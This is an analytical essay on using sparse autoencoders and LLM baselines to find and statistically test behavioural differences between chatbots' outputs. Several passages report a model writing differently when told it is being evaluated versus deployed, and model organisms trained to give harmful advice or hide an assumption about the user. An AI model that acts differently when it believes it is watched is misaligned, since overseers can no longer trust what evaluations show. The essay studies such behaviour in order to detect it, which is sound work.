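# Testing hypotheses about model behaviour that come from sparse-autoencoder analysis of outputs

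## How sparse autoencoders turn model outputs into hypotheses

Output diffing is the search for properties that are more frequent in one language model's responses than in another's. A developer who replaces one version of a chatbot with the next, or a researcher who compares chatbots from rival companies, usually has benchmark scores for both models. These scores measure how many questions each model gets right, but not whether one model hedges more, asks more questions back, or uses more tables. Anyone could check for one of these habits by counting how often it occurs, but it is hard to know which habits to look for.

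Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer one way to generate hypotheses about model behaviour. An SAE is a neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a long list of numbers, few of them non-zero at once. Researchers first applied SAEs to language models to study what happens inside them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to study texts instead. They passed two models' responses through an SAE, looked for the numbers that were non-zero more often for one model, and turned these into hypotheses of the form "model A's responses do X more often than model B's".

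Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs suit tasks like output diffing, where the researcher does not yet have a concept to look for. An SAE supplies tens of thousands of candidate concepts without anyone having to think of them. In large evaluations, simpler methods beat SAEs at tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs.

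### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activations. Single entries in that vector are hard to interpret, because one entry tends to respond to many unrelated things. An SAE takes the vector, x, and computes a longer one, a:

a = σ(Wx + b)

This step is the encoder. W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned in training, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of a at zero. The decoder then tries to recover the original vector:

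x̂ = Da + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c so that x̂ comes as close as possible to x while a stays sparse. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to make a sparse. One adds a penalty, so that training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero entries in a. The other keeps only the K largest entries of a for each input and sets the rest to zero.

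Each entry of a is a latent. The decoder computes x̂ by multiplying each latent's value by its own column of D and adding the results to c. Each latent therefore has a fixed direction in the model's activation space, and the SAE must rebuild each token's vector from a small number of these directions. SAEs are designed this way because a large body of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains few. A network that can use only a few directions at a time should therefore learn directions that match concepts, and it often does. However, training optimizes only for reconstruction and sparsity, so the resulting latents are numbered but not named.

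A second language model later writes a label for each latent. It receives texts on which the latent is active and texts on which it is not, and the label briefly describes what distinguishes the active texts.

Jiang and colleagues used an existing SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The SAE works on the activations at layer 50 and has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 came with labels. Goodfire reports that 121 latents are active at once, which is under 0.2% of the total.

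### Why the reader need not be the writer

Interpretability researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand, which requires the model's weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or xAI has the weights of GPT-5 or Grok-4, but these models' responses are ordinary text, and Llama can compute activations for any text. If GPT-5 writes an apology, Llama's activations on those words will reflect that they are an apology. Llama serves here as the reader model, and the same reader model and SAE can be used on responses from any number of models.

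The price is that the search covers only those properties for which this particular SAE has a latent. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire's account of the release, acknowledge that the SAE captures only a fraction of what the model computes. They also removed about 3.5% of the latents beforehand. Some of these were dead, meaning never active, and most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. If two models differed mainly in how they write about violent crime, the method might well miss it. (The removal would account for roughly 2,300 latents, a little over half of the 4,015 that lack a label.)

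The same limit is clearer with a smaller SAE. Jiang and colleagues planted ten Croatian texts full of emojis in a collection of a thousand documents and searched for the pattern with a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The search failed, and the SAE had no latent whose label contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

### From activations to frequency differences

The paper's two lead authors, Nick and Lily, first described the method in a blog post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, which likens latents to tags on a text. The calculation amounts to tagging every response and comparing how often each tag occurs.

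The method begins with a set of prompts that every model answers. To compare chat models, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put questions to chatbots and vote on the answers. Every response then goes through the reader. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper which tested a rebuilt version of the pipeline, notes that the original fed in only the responses, without the prompts. This is a limitation because a latent for tables is active on a table whether or not the user asked for one.

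The reader and the SAE produce a list of 65,536 numbers for each token, one per latent, so a 300-token response yields 300 lists. Max-pooling reduces these to one list by keeping each latent's highest value in the response. Each pooled value is then converted to a yes or no for whether the latent is active in the response. In the paper's appendix, a latent is active if at least one token activates it, though the main text says "more than one" token. The rebuilt version counts any value above zero as active, which agrees with the appendix.

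For each latent, the frequency difference is

(share of A's responses in which it is active) − (share of B's responses in which it is active)

in percentage points. With more than two models, Jiang and colleagues choose one as the target and subtract the highest share found among the others. This is a demanding rule. A latent active in 60% of the target's responses, 55% of one rival's and 10% of everyone else's gets a difference of 5 points, because the aim is to find what is peculiar to the target.

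Max-pooling discards how often a property occurs within a response. Nick and Lily chose it because they cared about how strongly a property is present at its peak. They did not investigate alternatives thoroughly, and they acknowledge that another method would better distinguish a short text with one occurrence from a long text with many.

Length can also distort the comparison directly. Suppose a latent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being active on any token, the same for both models. The chance of at least one activation in a response of n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 18% for 200 tokens and 55% for 800. If model A writes 800-token responses and model B writes 200-token ones, this latent shows a difference of 37 percentage points even though its activation rate per token is the same for both. Real activations are not independent from token to token, so these numbers are only illustrative,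 but longer responses generally make at least one activation more likely. Goodfire's interface also accepts at most 2,048 tokens, and the researchers kept to texts below that limit.

### From latents to sentences

The next step keeps the 200 latents with the largest differences above 3 percentage points. This threshold is low enough for chance differences to pass. For a latent active in half of all responses, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 1,000 responses is about 2.2 points, so some such latents will differ by 3 points even when the two models behave identically. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this noise somewhat. Ranking helps when the real differences are large enough to fill the top 200 places ahead of the chance ones.

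The labels supplied with the SAE are often too loose to use as is. In one test, the researchers had a language model rewrite 500 chatbot responses in thirteen tones and checked whether the top latents matched each tone. For the casual tone, the top label was "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which fits well. For the "organized" tone, the top label was "Question and answer transition points in educational content", and the third latent was about the Qt programming framework and other technology terms beginning with Q. Nick and Lily concluded that one has to look at the texts as well as the labels.

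So the pipeline relabels all 200 latents. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, receives ten texts that activate the latent and ten that do not, with double angle brackets around every activating token. It is instructed to find the most specific property that the first ten share and the other ten lack. It is also told to consider the words before each marked token, since a latent may respond to a whole phrase but activate only at its end. It returns a short label and a one-sentence description.

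Many of the 200 latents overlap, and some remain unclear, so the language model merges them in a further step. For each latent, it receives the new description, one activating text, one non-activating text and the frequency difference. Its task is to identify the most significant and interesting differences, and it may discard latents whose description does not match the marked tokens. It writes at most ten hypotheses of one or two sentences each. Every hypothesis begins "This response..." and leaves out the names of the models being compared, so that someone can later check whether it applies to a single response. One hypothesis for Grok-4, for example, describes a response that asks for more context to clarify what the user wants.

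Each hypothesis also comes with a number that is easy to misread. When several latents support one hypothesis, the instructions are to report the largest of their frequency differences. At this point, nobody has counted how many responses fit the hypothesis itself.

### A worked example

Take two models, A and B, with 1,000 responses each, and three latents. All the figures are invented.

One of A's responses contains the sentence "It might be a strain." The first latent has the value 2.1 on "might", 0.4 on "strain" and zero on every other token in the response. Its pooled value is 2.1, so the latent counts as active in this response. A response with "might" in every line would also count only once. Repeating this for all 2,000 responses and all three latents gives the following counts.

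| Label | Active in A | Active in B | Frequency difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite hedging phrases | 420 | 290 | +13.0 points |
| Advice to see a professional | 180 | 110 | +7.0 points |
| Numbered lists | 510 | 495 | +1.5 points |

The third latent is dropped because it falls below the threshold, although it is the most frequent of the three in both models. Relabelling might change the first label to "statements that something may or might be the case" if the marked tokens are mostly words such as "may" and "might". The language model then merges the two remaining latents into one hypothesis: "This response qualifies its claims and advises the user to consult a professional." It attributes the property to A and includes the figure of 13 points.

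The counts do not support that figure, even if both labels are perfect. The sentence is true only of responses that do both things. Depending on how much the two groups of responses overlap, there could be anywhere from 0 to 180 such responses in A and from 0 to 110 in B, so the frequency difference for the sentence could be anywhere from −11 to +18 points. If the language model had written "or" instead of "and", the range would be +2 to +31 points.

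### What the output leaves unproved

A reader who takes the sentence about model A as a finding makes four inferences that the pipeline has not tested.

The label may not fit the latent. A language model wrote the label after seeing twenty texts, and the latent may be active on thousands of others that the label does not describe. The latent may also stay at zero on texts where the label would apply. Jiang and colleagues mention a known cause of this, feature absorption, in which a narrower latent activates in place of a broader one on some texts. For example, a latent for hedging might stay at zero on medical hedges because a separate latent for medical disclaimers activates instead. How well the label fits varies a good deal between latents.

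A further inference is that the property itself differs between the two sets of texts. The counts are of latents, and both merging and response length can make a latent's frequency differ from that of the property the sentence describes. To test the inference, someone has to check each response against the sentence.

Even if that check succeeds, it covers only 1,000 prompts of one kind, so we still wouldn't know whether A hedges more when people ask for code or legal advice. The pipeline also picks 200 latents out of 65,536 because their differences are large on these prompts. This favours latents whose differences are inflated by chance, so the differences will tend to shrink on a fresh sample.

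The last inference is about cause. The latents belong to Llama, so their activity on A's text is not evidence of what happens inside A when it writes. The subtraction also does not identify what made the texts differ. Jiang and colleagues also ran the subtraction on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a system prompt telling it that it was under evaluation. The arithmetic is the same as for two separately trained models, so a frequency difference alone cannot show whether it comes from training or from the instructions given with the prompt.

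## The case that grading the compared outputs is enough

The claim that model A's responses contain hedging more often than model B's is a claim about two sets of texts. Someone can check a historian's claim that one newspaper used the word "riot" more often than another in 1919 by counting the word in both, without finding out why the editors chose it. Jiang and colleagues test hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder in much the same way. A language model labels each response as having the property or not, and the researchers compare the totals.

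The best argument for this view is that the SAE plays no part in that count. The grader looks for the property the hypothesis describes, so a hypothesis based on a wrong label or carelessly merged latents should show a small difference or none. In the worked example above, reading the 2,000 responses would replace the range of −11 to +18 points with a single number.

A causal test would also answer a different question. The test would be steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations while it writes. If Llama is the model reading the outputs, steering it would show what changes Llama's writing, but the claim is about Grok-4's. And a company choosing between two chatbots is affected by how they behave, whatever the cause.

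### What the researchers compared

Jiang and colleagues used ten models that were current in 2025: Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Qwen3-235B. They compared each of three target models, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other nine on 1,000 chat prompts. Newer models have since replaced these ten, so the figures below are evidence about the method more than about today's chatbots.

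Another test, also on 1,000 chat prompts, compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images as well as text, with Vicuna-7B, the language model its developers finetuned to make it. The last test used 2,000 programming problems to compare Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without an evaluation prompt, and included a third condition in which a system prompt said that the model was deployed in production.

For each hypothesis, the LLM judge receives the sentence and one response. Its instructions omit the user's prompt and the name of the model that wrote the response. The judge must explain its decision in three to five sentences, then answer yes or no, defaulting to no when in doubt. The judge-verified frequency difference is the difference between the models' shares of yes answers, and Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if it exceeds 1 point. With ten models, they again subtract the highest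 share among the other models from the target's share.

The judge is independent of the SAE but less independent of the rest of the pipeline, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the language-model work in the study, including relabelling latents and judging. If it classifies sarcasm in an unusual way, it may do so at both stages.

These are the main differences that the judge upheld:

| Target | Property of the response | Difference | Closest rival |
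|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help, often in its last line | +46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context to clarify what the user wants | +45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Warns that its information may be unreliable or subjective | +20.4 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| Grok-4 | Admits that it may have misunderstood or fallen short | +19.3 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | +38.1 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
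| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains garbled or wrongly encoded characters | +35.4 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!" or a similar phrase | +50.9 | Qwen3-235B |
| LLaVA-Next | Appeals to what everybody supposedly knows | +15.9 | Vicuna-7B |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is evaluated | Gives a structured, step-by-step analysis | +22.3 | No system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is deployed | Breaks the problem into steps or cases | +18.2 | No system prompt |

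Most of these are easy to picture. In one published example, a user poses a riddle about eggs in a carton, then asks how many have left the basket. Grok-4 points out that the riddle never mentions a basket, answers under more than one reading, and invites the user to explain if none fits.

The garbled characters are certainly in the texts, but either the model or the software that fetched or saved the responses could have put them there. Counting them doesn't show which.

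### How far a count supports the words around it

Grok-4's two largest differences are nearly equal, and GPT-5 comes closest to it on both. The second hypothesis includes polite phrases such as "let me know", so a single closing line could satisfy both hypotheses, and they may well count one habit twice. In a summary for lay readers, Jiang and colleagues describe Grok-4 as expressing more caution around ambiguous queries. The egg riddle fits that description, but a response that answers a clear question and ends with "let me know if you want more detail" does not. A lenient judge might still count that response as a request for context.

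The paper's summary table also differs from its full list in places. The summary gives "clarifies ambiguities" as +20 points for Grok-4, but no row in the full list matches both the wording and the size. The row about clarifying the user's intent has +45.6, and the row with +20.4 is about disclaimers. The row about admitting a misunderstanding is close in meaning but has +19.3. For LLaVA-Next, the summary gives +8.6 for nonsensical uses of words like "everybody" or "nobody", as when the model refuses a sexual request and then adds that nobody likes a dirty talker. The nearest row in the full list, on appeals to common knowledge, has +15.9. The sarcasm entry does agree, at about 5 points in both.

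Perhaps the researchers judged two wordings of the same latent, or the tables come from different runs. Neither would be a counting error. But if the "everybody" entries do come from the same latent, rewording the hypothesis nearly doubled the difference. A judge-verified figure applies to the exact sentence the judge received and may not hold for a paraphrase.

In the comparison of system prompts, the researchers themselves made the change, on the same model and the same problems, so counting does support the causal claim that adding the prompt changed the responses. But the counts don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Flash works more methodically because it believes someone is testing it. The deployment prompt had a similar effect, and the paper compares each prompt with no prompt, so any short system prompt might make the model more methodical. To isolate the effect of being evaluated, one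 could subtract the deployment figures from the evaluation figures for the same sentence, or add a neutral prompt as a control.

### How the SAE hypotheses fared against those from a language model

Jiang and colleagues also built two baselines that don't use an SAE. In both, a language model reads the responses to the same prompt and lists how the target model's response differs. One baseline, LLM-S, summarises these lists into at most ten hypotheses. The other, LLM-C, sorts the listed differences into ten clusters and writes a sentence for each. The same judge then grades all the hypotheses.

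The verification rate is the share of hypotheses that pass the 1-point threshold. The SAE had a higher rate than either baseline in all three comparisons among the frontier models, and a similar rate to the baselines in the comparisons between two sets of responses. Jiang and colleagues suggest that summaries and clusters compress too much when there are many models to distinguish, so the resulting sentence no longer describes anything specific to the target. An SAE starts from a fixed list of properties, which are less expressive but easy to add up across responses.

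The SAE pipeline had a higher rate of valid hypotheses than LLM-C but did not find more of them. Across the three frontier-model comparisons, the published lists contain ten valid hypotheses from the SAE pipeline, nine from LLM-S and eleven from LLM-C. With ten clusters per comparison, LLM-C should have proposed thirty hypotheses, of which 37% passed. The SAE pipeline must have proposed fewer than thirty to reach a higher rate with ten valid hypotheses, and its instructions allow it to propose fewer than ten per comparison. A higher rate is useful to someone who has to check every hypothesis by hand, but less useful to someone who mainly worries about missing something.

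The SAE hypotheses did have larger differences. Averaging the same lists gives 27 points for the SAE, 15 for LLM-C and 8 for LLM-S. Part of the gap seems to come from the wording. All three methods noticed that GPT-OSS-120B likes tables, and the differences were 38.1, 34.6 and 7.7 points. The LLM-S sentence combined tables with numbered sections and clear headings, which are common in other models' responses too. LLM-C also found Grok-4's closing offer of further help, at +46.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's opening phrases, it wrote a vaguer sentence about engaging or appreciative openings and got 13.1 points instead of 50.9. (That row gives the closest rival as "Moderate", which is not one of the ten models, so the 13.1 may not be reliable.)

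Jiang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one hypothesis is true of the target's response and of no other model's. This corrects for overlap, since a second hypothesis about the same closing line adds little coverage. The SAE had better coverage in the frontier-model comparisons and similar or slightly worse coverage in the rest. A later comparison, which shares one author with this study, found a smaller difference between the two approaches.

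The case for the SAE is also one of cost. The table gives the tokens that each method used to generate its hypotheses.

| Comparison | SAE | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models against nine others each | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Evaluation and deployment prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

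The baselines used roughly two to eight times as many tokens. The difference is largest when researchers compare many models, because the reader processes each response once and they can reuse the result, whereas the baselines must reread everything for each new target.

These figures leave out the grading, which the whole view depends on. Llama read 2.4 million tokens for the frontier-model comparisons, or about 240 for each of the 10,000 responses. A judge that checks one hypothesis against every response has to read roughly the same 2.4 million tokens again. Ten hypotheses would take 24 million, before counting the judge's instructions and written reasoning. That is close to the total for a whole LLM baseline. The SAE reduces the computation needed to find hypotheses, but testing them this way takes the same amount whichever method proposed them.

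Jiang and colleagues also tested the SAE on differences they knew in advance. One test used the chatbot responses rewritten in thirteen tones, and the other compared film descriptions from one genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 rated how closely the labels of the top five latents matched the true tone or genre, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. The SAE averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked for the top difference in a sentence, it scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

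So the SAE can recover large known differences, though it was no better at this than a language model that read the texts directly. The scoring may have favoured the SAE slightly, because GPT-5 was told to use the closest match where a text listed several items, which would help a list of five labels more than a single sentence. Average scores were notably worse with SAEs for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. These tests measure how well the SAE generates hypotheses and don't check the judge's yes and no answers.

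### What a 1-point threshold lets through

Suppose that two models have a property in the same share p of their responses in the long run, and that a researcher collects n responses from each. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 20% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a threshold of 1 point is only 0.56 standard errors above zero. If the two models don't differ, a hypothesis that one of them has more of the property would still pass about 29% of the time, even with a judge that never makes a mistake.

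The same 1-point threshold is much stricter against nine rivals, because the target has to beat the best of them. If all ten models had the property in 20% of their responses, a given target would lead every rival by at least a point about 2% of the time. The threshold is less strict when one rival matches the target and the rest are far behind, because the comparison is then effectively between two models. It is therefore weakest for pairs like LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B.

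These percentages assume that someone wrote the hypothesis before seeing the responses, but in the pipeline the judge grades the same responses that suggested it. Suppose A and B hedge equally often in the long run, but A's sample happens to contain 30 more hedged responses than B's. The hedging latent shows +3 points, the pipeline writes a hypothesis about hedging, and an accurate judge also counts +3 points. The judge has confirmed that the hypothesis describes these responses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* therefore treats hypotheses' pass rate on their own data as a consistency check, and uses other prompts to measure whether they generalise.

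A defender can reply that the claim was only about these texts, and that a correct count of them has no sampling error. That is true, but few people want to know about 1,000 particular responses to 1,000 particular prompts. The paper's abstract says that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other frontier models, which reads as a claim about how the model behaves in general. Jiang and colleagues did write new prompts to test other hypotheses in the same paper, about role-play and about the training data of a model called Tulu-3.

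### What pairing by prompt changes

The calculation above treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, but both models answered the same prompts. A question about chest pain will draw a disclaimer from almost any chatbot, and a request for a limerick from almost none. Prompts on which the models agree add nothing to the difference between them. Only the prompts on which they disagree matter. If b is the number of prompts where only A's response has the property, and c the number where only B's does, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

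√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose two models each show the property in 200 of 1,000 responses. If the responses were unrelated, both models would show it on about 40 prompts and they would disagree on 320, which gives the same standard error of 1.8 points as before. If both show it on 120 prompts, they disagree on 160, and the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. A 1-point difference is still less than one standard error. For it to equal two standard errors, the models could disagree on only about 25 prompts in 1,000.

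Giving both models the same prompts also prevents a difference in prompts from being mistaken for a difference in behaviour. If A had answered more medical questions than B, it would show more disclaimers without being any more cautious. Pairing does not solve the problem of testing a hypothesis on the same responses that suggested it.

### Which differences are too large for chance

Noise is unlikely to explain the large differences. The standard error is largest when p is 50%, and even then it is only about 2.2 points. Grok-4's lead of 46.3 points is more than twenty times that.

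Most of the differences also survive a strict correction for the number of latents searched. Among 65,536 latents, a few will show large differences by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which is standard and conservative, divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. This raises the threshold to about five standard errors, or at most 11 points. Of the ten valid SAE hypotheses about Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight exceed this threshold. The correction is a rough guide, because it covers the latents but not every sentence that a language model might write about them. For these eight, the difference is unlikely to disappear in a fresh sample of similar prompts, although it might shrink somewhat.

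The other two hypotheses are that GPT-OSS-120B gives a short, direct answer first (+2.6) and that Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees sarcastically (+1.2). They count as much as the others in the verification rate. For LLaVA-Next, only the difference for appeals to common knowledge exceeds 11 points. Sarcasm, at +5.1, would probably pass an ordinary test of a single hypothesis chosen in advance. The remaining two hypotheses have differences of 1.4 and 1.3 points.

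Small differences need not be noise, however. One of these last two is that LLaVA-Next produces strings of corrupted characters. If that happened in 15 of its responses and 2 of Vicuna's, the difference would be 1.3 points and more than three standard errors from zero. If the counts were 213 and 200, the difference would also be 1.3 points, but chance could easily explain it. The published lists give only the differences, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth. A fixed threshold can also reject a real difference. If a model gave dangerous advice in 8 of 1,000 responses and its rival gave it in none, the difference would be 0.8 points and the hypothesis would count as invalid.

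## The case that a plain language model produces hypotheses that hold up as well

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026), Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and colleagues compared the SAE pipeline with an improved LLM baseline, in which a language model reads pairs of responses and proposes the differences itself. They set aside 500 prompts for testing, because a hypothesis that a judge upholds on the responses that suggested it may not hold on new ones. On these prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally reliable.

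If that result is right, an SAE isn't necessary for getting hypotheses that hold up on new data. The baseline needs only a good language model available through an API and a small model for comparing sentences, whereas the SAE pipeline needs a large open model to process the texts and an SAE already trained for that model.

### Where the LLM baseline comes from

The approach goes back to *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to measure the traits by which users recognise a chatbot, such as a friendly tone or heavy use of bold type. It treats each trait as an axis, for example from formal to friendly.

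GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, with both models' responses, and proposes axes on which the responses differ. For each of the most frequently proposed axes, two cheaper models judge whether model A's response is higher (1), lower (−1) or about the same (0). Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its verdict is set to 0 if it changes with the order. The average verdict over all prompts is the separability score. The researchers drop axes with a score below 0.05 and axes on which the judges agree too little. A simple classifier then uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which response, and GPT-4o looks for further axes in the pairs it misclassified.

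When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, their system's axes identified which model wrote which answer in 80% of held-out pairs. Ten generic axes that GPT-4o listed in advance did so in 72%. They also compared human answers with GPT-3.5's, where 200 annotators had already described the differences. The system recovered most of these differences but missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts. They warn that the judges are often wrong and that separate runs can produce different axes.

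Jiang and colleagues built their two LLM baselines from the discovery stage only. The clustering baseline generates each hypothesis from the five differences nearest a cluster's centre. A thousand prompts can easily yield several thousand differences, so the ten clusters will tend to mix unrelated ones, and five examples may not represent the whole cluster. Some of the SAE's lead may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

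### The improved baseline, step by step

Kempf and colleagues first give Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt and both models' responses to it. Gemini lists the differences and notes which model shows each property more strongly.

They then replace "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" become the same sentence. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, with similar meanings close together. The researchers compress these vectors to 30 dimensions and cluster them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions without a fixed number of clusters and can leave out isolated differences. Gemini writes one hypothesis for each cluster, specific enough to check on new data.

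The last step is to decide which model shows each trait more. Suppose a cluster about long answers contains 200 differences, and A is the more verbose model in 150 of them. That is 75%, so the hypothesis becomes "A gives longer answers". If A were more verbose in only 120, or 60%, the researchers would discard the cluster because their cut-off is 65%. This removes many habits that both models share before a judge has to look at them.

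They also changed the SAE pipeline. The reader model now receives the prompt along with the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" Max-pooling covers only the response tokens, so a latent that is active only on the prompt doesn't count. The pipeline generates 40 hypotheses instead of 10, to come closer to the LLM baseline's number. Gemini then rephrases the SAE hypotheses in the baseline's format, so that differences in phrasing don't sway the evaluation.

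Both methods generate hypotheses from 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The 500 held-out prompts test whether a hypothesis generalises to more conversations of the same kind.

### Frequency and accuracy

For each held-out prompt, a judge (again Gemini 2.5 Flash) receives the prompt, the two responses in random order and up to ten hypotheses. It has no information about which model a hypothesis is supposed to favour. For each hypothesis, it picks the response that fits better, or neither. The verdict J is 1 if it picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Over n pairs of responses,

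frequency = (number of pairs with J = 1 or J = −1) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J = 1 or J = −1)

An accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss. Earlier work combined the two measures into one number. The share of pairs that point the right way is frequency × accuracy, and the share that point the wrong way is frequency × (1 − accuracy). Subtracting gives

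difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

VibeCheck's separability score has this form, and the judge-verified frequency difference is closely related. Kempf and colleagues object that very different hypotheses can get the same score. Here is their example, worked out for 500 pairs.

| | Narrow hypothesis | Broad hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the judge picks a response | 50 | 500 |
| Right way | 50 | 275 |
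| Wrong way | 0 | 225 |
| Frequency | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 55% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.3 points | 4.4 points |

The last row, which applies the formula for paired prompts from the previous section, adds to their objection. A ten-point difference is more than seven standard errors for the narrow hypothesis but only a little over two for the broad one, so it is much stronger evidence in the narrow case.

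The results include a similar case. Two LLM hypotheses about a finetuned Gemma model are that it repeats itself (94.1% accuracy, 13.6% frequency) and that it confidently invents information (72.0% accuracy, 26.5% frequency). The difference is about 12 points for each. Someone who sees a single repetitive response can guess which model wrote it with some confidence, but an invented fact is a much weaker clue.

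The name "frequency" is slightly misleading, because a property that every response shares could have a frequency of zero. The judge is instructed to answer "neither" when both responses fit equally well, but only after applying four tie-breaking rules. For a common property such as clear formatting, these rules may lead the judge to choose based on slight differences, which would raise frequency and lower accuracy.

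### Results for Qwen and Gemini

Two of the three comparisons use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to show a known behaviour. One is Qwen-2.5-7B after training on risky financial advice, which makes it give harmful advice on other subjects as well. The third compares the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025.

The table lists some of the hypotheses that Kempf and colleagues publish, in shortened form. The differences follow from the formula above. The abstraction score, from 1 to 5, is higher for hypotheses about overall behaviour than for those about particular words or symbols.

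| Model and method | Property | Accuracy | Frequency | Difference | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LLM | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, LLM | Much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 73.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen, LLM | Invented or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, SAE | Counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% | 16.0 | 5.0 |
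| Qwen, SAE | Connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini preview, LLM | Tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview, LLM | Clear formatting, headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 35.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview, SAE | Table syntax, especially pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini preview, SAE | Mathematical symbols, units and notation | 78.7% | 18.8% | 10.8 | 2.7 |

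Both methods found that the Qwen model gives harmful advice. The LLM hypothesis is more direct and was 100% accurate, but it applied to only about 17 pairs. That result is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the long-run accuracy could still be as low as about 80%. The SAE hypothesis applied to five times as many pairs and was almost as accurate. However, it also covers advice that merely goes against common practice, so some of the extra pairs may not involve harm.

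The hypothesis about connecting words combines a trivial property, the use of words such as "as", "or" and "and", with a serious one, encouragement of harmful acts. A judge could reach 91% accuracy by looking only for the serious property, so the result is not evidence that connecting words matter. Kempf and colleagues note that the SAE hypotheses for Qwen often combine such details with the behaviour itself.

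Only the LLM baseline reported that the finetuned Qwen writes much shorter responses. The researchers checked this and found that its responses averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original model. This gap also makes the SAE analysis harder, since some latents may reach the candidate list only because one model writes more.

The researchers checked the Gemini table hypotheses without a judge by using a pattern-matching rule to search for table syntax. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. That difference of 13.2 percentage points is reasonably close to the 10.6 implied by the judge's verdicts on the LLM hypothesis. A similar check found that LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE pipeline reported the extra mathematical notation explicitly, while the LLM baseline only implied it by describing the stable version as lacking advanced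 formatting.

Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the two model organisms. On the Gemini versions, the SAE averaged 72.3% and the LLM baseline 63.4%. Kempf and colleagues call the methods closely matched here, but the SAE was 9 points ahead in what is the only comparison between two versions of a commercial model. They suggest that both methods were less accurate on Gemini because its versions differ more subtly than a model organism does from its base.

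### The hidden assumption that neither method found

The other model organism is Gemma-2-9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this. Both instead reported that the model had become generally worse, with shorter answers, repetition and some incomplete text.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. They confirmed that the model does make the assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal it, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They sampled 200 responses to each of these from both the original and the finetuned model, and had two judges look for the assumption. It appeared in fewer than 7% of responses from either model, and the original model's rate was slightly higher, though not significantly.

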